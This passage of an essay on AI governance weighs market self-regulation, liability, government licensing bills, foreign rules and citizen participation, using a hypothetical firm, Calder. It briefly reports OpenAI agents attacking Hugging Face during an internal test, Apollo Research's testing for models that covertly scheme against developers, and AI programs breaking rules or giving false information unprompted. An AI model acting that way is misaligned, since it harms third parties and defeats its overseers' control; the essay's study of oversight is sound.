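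ITIF makes the wage claim in one parenthetical sentence and gives no figures. Even if the claim is right, it answers a complaint about economic efficiency, and the pope's complaint was also about who decides. Calder could pay excellent wages and still choose what risks to impose on people who never bought anything from it. Economies of scale also fit awkwardly with Sacks's case for competition, since they tend to leave fewer competitors. ITIF is more persuasive on timing. It notes that *Rerum Novarum* came after more than a century of industrial development, while nobody yet knows how the AI market will turn out.

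### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, expresses the fear of state power in religious terms. In September 2025 he began four lectures on the biblical Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The organisers allowed no phones or streaming, according to Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, but leaked audio reached the Washington Post in October. The magazine First Things published an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, "Voyages to the End of the World", in its November issue. Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, and a second essay had followed by July.

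In Christian scripture the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ before the end of the world. Thiel expects him to arrive as a benefactor with the slogan "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel's political argument starts from people's fears of nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and AI. No country can remove these dangers alone, so Thiel told the New York Times, in an interview quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, that people's default solution is "one-world governance". Someone who wanted to rule the world would therefore talk constantly about catastrophe and offer to regulate whatever might cause it.

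The resulting world state would be stagnant, and Thiel sees AI as the only promising technology for escaping stagnation, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He therefore regards people who want to restrain AI, and climate campaigners such as Greta Thunberg, as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him, adds that the United States might be the *katechon*, the force that holds the Antichrist back in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, but could become the Antichrist itself if it turned into a uniform world order.

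Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the second essay as a portrait of a technology and climate regulator. That description fits Thiel's wider campaign better than it fits the text. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who according to the essay believed he lived in the end times, and his quarrel with the theologian Hans Küng. The essay lists AI among the dangers that young people fear but makes no argument about regulating it.

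Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, replied to Thiel on the eve of the Rome lectures. He called Thiel above all a "political theologian" at the heart of Silicon Valley, whose ideas radicalise Western values such as individuality, technological progress and competition (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). The Jesuit theologian Antonio Spadaro objected that, under Thiel's theory, any attempt to regulate AI or create global bodies becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist", and the Gospel becomes a tool of geopolitical analysis. The Spadaro quotation comes from Yuin Labs' *Termites*, an essay on a little-known website.

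Part of Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the Bible. People can flee a bad national government, or a rival state can defeat it, but a bad world government would leave nowhere to flee and no rival to defeat it. That is a serious reason to distrust a permanent global regulator, but a much weaker reason to distrust a national law, a court or a treaty that countries can leave. It also doesn't favour companies in particular, because a single company that came to dominate AI everywhere by promising safety would pose the same problem. The religious framing makes the claim very hard to test. As Lichtenberg points out, if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss the merits of a regulation in good faith. Thiel has investments that benefit from light oversight, though Lichtenberg does not take this as proof that Thiel is insincere.

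### How far existing law reaches

Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. In most American states, a person injured by a defective product can sue its maker without proving that the maker was careless. Because liability grows with the harm, it costs a start-up whose products do no harm very little, unlike an audit. It also leaves each company to find the cheapest way to make its products safe.

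This works best when an identifiable victim can trace the damage to one company, as Hugging Face could. It works badly for very large harms. Suppose Calder is worth $1 trillion and expects to earn $20 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The average damage is $50 billion, more than twice the gain. But Calder cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is only $10 billion, and the release looks profitable. Some harms also break no law, such as the loss of a job to a cheaper machine.

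Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false statements about safety. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

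So existing law has some force, and enforcing it did not require a new agency. But the commission investigates after the event, and it has no general power to approve a model before release or to stop a training run. Its authority over unfair practices depends on injury to consumers, so it does not easily cover an accident during a company's internal testing, before there are any customers.

Liability may be more useful as a support for other rules than as a replacement for them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the mandatory tests in a proposed federal framework could not block a release, and treats liability for severe harms as the backstop.

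Existing law now also includes rules written for AI. California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Trump says the industry has enough regulation, but in December 2025 he issued an order seeking to override state AI laws. Anyone who wants to rely on existing law has to say whether these state laws should remain in force.

### Objecting to rules, or to one kind of rule

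Opponents of current proposals differ on how much regulation they would accept. Neil Chilson came close to rejecting all new rules in testimony to Congress in April 2025, when he advised lawmakers to remove old regulatory barriers and resist the impulse to add new ones (Chilson 2025). Sacks says that critics like him have never opposed all regulation, only rules that an industry uses to protect itself from competition. He calls a model-approval agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

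Ball wants government to act on AI, but he disagrees with others about the design. According to 80,000 Hours, he has said his big concern is locking society into a bad arrangement that brings about the future people fear. He also criticised the pope for putting the Church in the role of a "European technocratic regulatory advocate". In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or their uses.

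His reasons are mostly technical. Training gets more efficient, so a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date. A rule about releases doesn't cover what companies do with a model before it goes on sale. Future models may also change daily or differ for each user, so a regulator would have no fixed version to approve.

Ball would have the government license private auditors, who would check whether a lab follows its safety plan and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. Private auditors could pay staff more than government agencies do and hire faster. The government could require the largest labs to hold a certificate, or it could buy only from certified companies. Even without a requirement, Ball expects that an uncertified lab would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers.

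Ball concedes that the auditors would at first be checking companies against plans the companies wrote themselves, but says nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions whether such auditors would be truly independent. An earlier version of the plan would also have protected certified labs from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, and in June Ball still listed a liability safe harbour as an option. Such protection would weaken the threat of lawsuits that Sacks counts on to keep the companies careful.

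## The case for control by governments

Even Dean Ball's private auditors would need a government licence. Supporters of public control think the government should also set the standard the auditors apply, and be able to stop a company that fails it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave the main reason at a conference on 8 October. "There's just too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Calder and Brandt faced such a problem in the payoff table. A government can impose the same duty on every company in its territory and punish any that refuse. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require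 every company to accept them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wrote to Senate leaders in September with a similar request. The letter, ARI (2026), asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, which usually campaigns on marriage and children.

Governments also answer to voters. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This is good evidence that the public would support government regulation of AI, but it doesn't show which rules voters want. Wiblin adds that AI was not among the top three issues in November's election, so few members of Congress can say that voters chose them for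 a particular AI policy. American decisions will also affect people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Dario Amodei's June essay compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which must pass technical checks before companies can sell them, as InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) adds that his main model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Supporters of licensing often compare AI with nuclear reactors too.

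The comparisons hold in one important respect, which is that the people at risk must take the maker's word unless someone else checks. Passengers can't inspect a wing, and patients can't test a pill. People living near a reactor depend on its operator without having bought anything, and hospitals that Calder's model might attack are in the same position. Societies decided long ago that the makers of aircraft, drugs and reactors must show their evidence to a public authority before their products are used.

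The comparisons with drugs and aircraft are weaker on what the authority would check. The American drug regulator asks whether a fixed substance is safe and effective for a named use, relying on trials in which harm shows up among the patients. A general model has no single use, and the harm that worries people most might happen only once. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but developers have no comparable calculation for a model. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it the way a maker can recall a dangerous pill.

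Nuclear reactors are the closest match to AI in when they can cause harm. An operator needs permission to build and run a reactor because an accident can happen before the plant sells any electricity. AI can also cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But inspectors can measure how close a reactor is to a runaway reaction, and nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

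The familiar industries provide good reasons for making companies produce evidence, but they don't provide a test for AI. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters when results are unclear. If Calder needs approval to sell its model, an unclear result keeps the model off the market, but if the authority can only halt a model after finding it dangerous, Calder can sell it.

### What a government could require

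In a risk assessment, a company writes down how its model could cause severe harm and what it is doing to prevent that. The laws in California, New York and Illinois combine published safety frameworks with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Amodei would also require an assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Anthropic's June framework, as The Decoder describes it, called for a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days.

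Companies can write frameworks and reports mainly to satisfy the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own separate policy. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for Meta or xAI to game. Independent audits would help, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a good enough report.

One form of government control is outside testing, in which the government or a tester it licenses examines the model itself. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a strong version run by the Department of Energy. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and barred them from releasing a model without taking part, according to Biometric Update's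 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. The institute also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

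An evaluator embedded in an AI company can follow a model's training, read internal records and see how staff use the model, while a visiting tester sees a finished model for a short time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify in public reports. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

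thezvi reports that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A statute could settle what evaluators may see, and give them a way to complain when a company refuses.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would require developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast. The power to require approval is the simplest to enforce, because releasing a system without approval is the offence. This power does not cover a model that Calder keeps for its own use.

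A government power to block training would cover a company's internal models. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one, and could stop a company that crossed a threshold without them, even if no disaster were imminent. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, he would tie any block to a defined administrative process. The agency would have to test unfinished versions during training, because nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists.

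Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

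Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. He compares the waiting period to a reactor's control rod, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

Suppose Calder needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The next five models would then take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, or about 230 days in all. A 90-day wait after each of the first four would add 360 days, so the fifth would arrive after about 590 days. With that wait, Calder could not produce more than about four generations a year, however fast the models became. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the limit would be 26 a year.

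The real delay would be shorter, because Calder could keep working with its older model during the wait. It could also make many small improvements and argue that none was "significantly" more capable. The rule gives people time to study each model, but it doesn't limit how much stronger each one may be.

**Liability.** Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the safety rules. The SAFE AI Act draft, a House proposal, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Calder's agent broke into a hospital by itself, the hospital would have to prove carelessness under Amodei's approach, but might not have to under the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the federal framework it studied stated liability for severe harms only as a principle and did not turn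 it into a usable standard.

**Public ownership.** Owning shares in a company doesn't always give a government control of it. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 and agreed not to take a board seat. Jayapal's framework doesn't call for public ownership, but it would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate. It would also forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

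A government can also build its own model. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. It was far less capable than the leading commercial models, but its makers published the training data and methods. A public project also trains people who could later staff a regulator. Unlike buying control of a company, building a public model does not restrain private companies.

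### Four designs for an American law

Amodei's November principles and the three main congressional proposals combine these powers differently. The table shows them as they stood on 4 December.

| | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A qualified agency, such as CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
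| Who tests | Government or licensed private testers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| At what point | Before training, internal use and release | When a model appears dangerous, with no licence needed | Before release | Before internal use and release, with some limits during development |
| With what power | Block any of these steps, and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Refuse approval | Set standards, block release, limit growth in capabilities, order emergency halts |
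| Status | Outline in an essay of 30 November | Original bill introduced 23 July, revision outlined 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals. Under the act, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim argues that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's informal approval system into law.

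The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, has not joined her revision. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the original would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. But its federal rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision, Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI draft would all keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do.

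Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would instead have overridden state laws, while creating a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any proposal that does not pass before the present Congress ends in January.

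The definition of a frontier company may matter as much as the government's powers over it. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects that today's leading models use about 100 times that much computing, so the threshold would include much weaker ones. The objection is fair for the computing threshold, but the financial tests would still exempt a small company.

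### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union already has binding rules, which apply to American companies that sell in Europe. Its lawmakers had to rework the AI Act to deal with generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calder, with revenue of $20 billion, that would be up to $600 million. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to release one.

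China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Since 2023 China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. These rules already give Chinese officials something close to prior approval, which they use to control political content as well as safety. Hot Air notes that China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so Amodei's worry extends beyond the United States.

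The British prime minister's proposed global pact on human control of AI is meant to cover labs that no single country's law can reach. But the pact would bind companies only after its members wrote it into their own laws, and each member would need a way to check that the others were complying. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, has useful experience with this kind of checking.

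### When the overseer is also a customer

Governments buy AI and use it to fight, police and spy. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. The complaint is a little unfair, since Amodei's June essay asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But it resembles David Sacks's warning about censorship and surveillance, and the events of 2026 give it some support.

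Early in the year the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. It argued that the models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the June export controls on two of the company's models, but without published criteria outsiders could not rule it out.

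The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about legitimacy. If private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks the public runs, it is odd to let one of them decide how an elected government's armed forces may operate. The government is also free to buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Banning a company across the department goes further, because it threatens every other supplier that might want to set similar terms.

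In this case the company wanted more restraint than the state did, which counts against the assumption that government control always makes AI safer. It counts less against having a safety regulator, because the administration acted as a customer and needed no AI safety statute to do so.

The second test is Maven, a military targeting system built by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

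Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Approval before release would probably have made little difference, because the problem apparently lay in how people used the system and what information they gave it. The Pentagon was both the user and the investigator. Anthropic did not have enough information to check, and the public had even less.

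### Limits on the overseer

Supporters of public control reply that the law should bind the government too. A statute could let officials block a model's release only for listed dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An official who wanted an unrelated favour from a company would then have to make a written finding that its model posed one of these dangers before holding up the release, and the company could challenge the finding in court.

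Courts can restrain an administration even in a defence dispute. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked several of them later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure while it considered the case. Anthropic's own draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to a federal judge. But litigation is slow compared with the few months in which a model earns most of its money, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A company that depends on official goodwill may also choose not to sue.

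An independent agency could keep the safety decision away from the department that wants to buy the model. All three congressional proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Formal independence offers only limited protection, since Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 although the law allowed removal only for cause. An agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would still be harder to pressure than CAISI, whose new head lasted only days.

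Publishing the reasons for a decision would help where neither courts nor agencies act. If the administration had explained in June what was wrong with Anthropic's models, other developers and outside researchers could have judged whether it treated all developers alike. Officials could withhold the details of a dangerous capability and still publish the standard they applied.

The most useful limit may be on what an overseer can demand. Congress could write any of the present bills so that the overseer can stop Calder from releasing a dangerous model but cannot make it remove safeguards, hand over its users' conversations or build a surveillance tool. This would protect a company in Anthropic's position from its regulator, though the Pentagon could still buy from another company instead.

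None of this would apply to a system the military already has. To control Maven, Congress would have to legislate on military use or refuse to pay for it. Congress can also demand the Minab findings. Elections can change how willing it is to act. Lau and colleagues report that after the November vote, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas.

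## The case for citizens, workers and civil society

Elections can make Congress more willing to use its powers over AI, but they seldom settle specific questions about it. In November, no one voted on how a chatbot should talk to a dying man about assisted suicide, or how firmly it should contradict a user who repeats a conspiracy theory.

Markets don't give people a say in how AI is guided either. Calder's customers can only accept or reject a whole product, and a patient whose hospital uses Calder's model isn't a customer.

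Supporters of a direct role for citizens argue that a few companies make decisions that change how other people work, learn and get medical care. In their view, nobody has the right to make such decisions for others without their consent, or at least without a procedure that includes them. If elections and markets don't supply that consent, they argue, something else has to. The pope's encyclical also supports unions, associations and other bodies that stand between the individual and the state.

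People who call for "democratising AI" may want more people to use it, help build it, share its profits or help govern it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, argued that the aim of shared governance is legitimacy, meaning that citizens accept the process behind a decision as fair even if they dislike the decision.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that the public should have a say in AI even when experts would choose well without it. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives without giving them a say. On this view, an engineer who picks excellent values for everyone still holds that power over them. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment in which groups divided up goods with the help of an algorithm. Participants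 thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the result, but not when they were told how it worked. However, 80% of the groups changed nothing, and Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division.

The case also depends on moral disagreement. If anyone could prove which values a chatbot should have, a company could justify building them in without consulting anyone else. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call the lack of such a proof a "justificatory gap", which a vote or a public deliberation might fill. But they think the argument works only if a model's values coerce the people who use it. That is hard to show for a chatbot that a user can close, but much easier for a model that decides whether someone gets unemployment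 benefit.

Citizens might also decide better than experts. The usual support for this idea is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of picking the right answer, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to 99.9%.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the theorem helps much here. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost certainly wrong. The theorem also applies to experts. A panel of 11 who are each right 70% of the time reaches the right verdict about 92% of the time, more often than the 101 citizens do. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, and the case for asking everyone began with doubt about that.

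### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons not to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy, because it has power over people only through institutions that already had it. A bank's scoring model can hurt a borrower because the bank can refuse the loan, and the law already governs banks. New participatory bodies would therefore duplicate legislatures, regulators and courts.

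Participatory processes would take a great deal of time and money, which the most marginalised people don't have, so better-off people would dominate them. A broad public can focus on some moral questions and overlook others. Participation is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it, since a biased hiring tool needs correcting whether or not anyone votes on it. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

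Wielinga and Buijsman reply that some power comes from the algorithms themselves, because social media networks and search engines could not exist without them. Frontier chatbots strengthen this reply. ChatGPT appeared ten months after Himmelreich's article, and people used it directly rather than through an older institution.

Supporters answer the objection that public participation duplicates the work of legislatures by saying that laws leave gaps. A law requiring watermarks on AI output, for example, does not settle whether companies may replace translators with AI. This is true, though a legislature can also make a democratic choice to leave a question to the market. To limit the burden on poorer participants, supporters would pay them and ask them to govern AI systems rather than help design those systems.

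Others answer the worry about expertise by dividing the work. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes that residents set the objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and that experts work within them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but accept that it may have real drawbacks.

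Himmelreich's objection is strongest on decisions that a statute can cover, such as whether Calder may release a model that can attack hospitals. An elected legislature can make that decision, and a regulator can apply it. His alternative works less well for a model's character, and here citizens have their best claim to a direct say. A government agency that decided how chatbots discuss religion or politics would be doing what David Sacks fears, and a company that decided alone would have no mandate.

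### Letting the public write a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested whether the public could write a chatbot's rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles by which a model criticises and revises its own answers. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, who used an online platform to propose 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

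About half of the concepts in the resulting public constitution matched Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained two small models, one on each document. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age and disability. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

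OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different design, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and twenty prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

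People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers, with some help from a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

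The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The company also chose the prompts and did not show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges these limits, and says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

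OpenAI has since said it is investing in public feedback of this kind. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, but its own staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts. The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that each ask around 1,000 people in dozens of countries what they want from AI, but no AI company has to act on the answers.

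Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts for *Going public* (2023) to find out why commercial labs rarely consult the public. The interviewees thought participation was worthwhile, but described it as expensive and scattered among separate teams.

A harsher explanation is that companies want the appearance of consent. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises the use of democratic tools to lend AI legitimacy "without any real accountability". Its example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic process, which offered ten grants of $100,000 but did not commit the company to following any of the results. The criticism is fair about who holds power, though publishing the data and the refusals does give outsiders evidence they can use against the company.

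Calder could make a consultation count by promising beforehand, for example, to adopt any rule that 70% of a random sample supported, unless an independent panel found it dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made such a promise in its experiment. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale for judging these promises by how much decision-making power a company hands over. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a published record of decided cases, like a court's, so that people can see how a company applies the principles they helped to write.

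### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group more time. Organisers draw members by lot, bring in speakers, and ask the group to agree on recommendations. Three early assemblies dealt with AI.

| | Who took part | What the organisers asked | Who had to act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide AI chatbots | Nobody. Meta commissioned the forum and kept the decision |
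| People's Panel on AI, London, November 2023 | 11 people | What they made of the debates around the British government's AI Safety Summit | Nobody |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February to April 2024 | 60 people, over three weekends | How the European Union should handle AI | Nobody. The Belgian government received the recommendations while it held the EU presidency |

Meta's forum was closer to a survey with discussion groups than to an assembly, which is how it could include so many people.

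A purely random draw of 60 people is too small to mirror a country reliably. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would have a 30% chance of getting no seat. Organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region, and have to decide which ones to include. Usually only a few of every hundred people they invite accept, and those who do are probably more interested in politics than those who don't.

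A sample of 1,000 avoids the first problem but not the others. If it is random, its overall results are accurate to about three percentage points. But if only 30 of the 1,000 live in Kenya, the margin of error for Kenyans is about 18 points, which is too wide for OpenAI to learn much about Kenya.

The answers also depend on the briefing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, includes a short briefing in an ordinary survey. In its AI questionnaire, the group told respondents that some programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given false information, and accidentally treated groups of people unfairly. Informed answers are more useful than snap ones, but whoever writes the briefing can bias the result, and a company that runs its own consultation also writes the briefing.

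Citizens' assemblies can influence policy without having the power to decide it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly prepared the question, but the decision got its authority from the referendum, in which every citizen could vote. No government has yet put a question about AI to both an assembly and a referendum.

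An essay on AI and democratic publics from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University objects to treating assemblies as the natural starting point. It argues that they appeal to engineers because they resemble an efficient way of adding up opinions. Members disband after deliberating, so nobody remains to check whether the company did what they asked. A lasting organisation can check, and can make trouble for the company if it did not comply.

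### What workers can bargain for

A union contract binds the company that signs it. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which then represented about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. It won rules that it can enforce through arbitration. Studios may not require a writer to use AI, may not count AI output as literary material, and must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. Video game performers struck for almost a year and in 2025 won the right to consent to digital copies of their voices and likenesses.

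But the writers' contract is with film studios rather than AI companies, so it controls how studios use chatbots and has no effect on how OpenAI trains them. The guild and the studios could not agree on whether writers' scripts may serve as training data, so the guild reserved its right to object.

Workers closer to the models have had less success. In 2023 more than 150 people in Kenya who label data or moderate content for technology companies voted to form a union. Many worked for outsourcing firms, so the technology companies could say they did not employ them.

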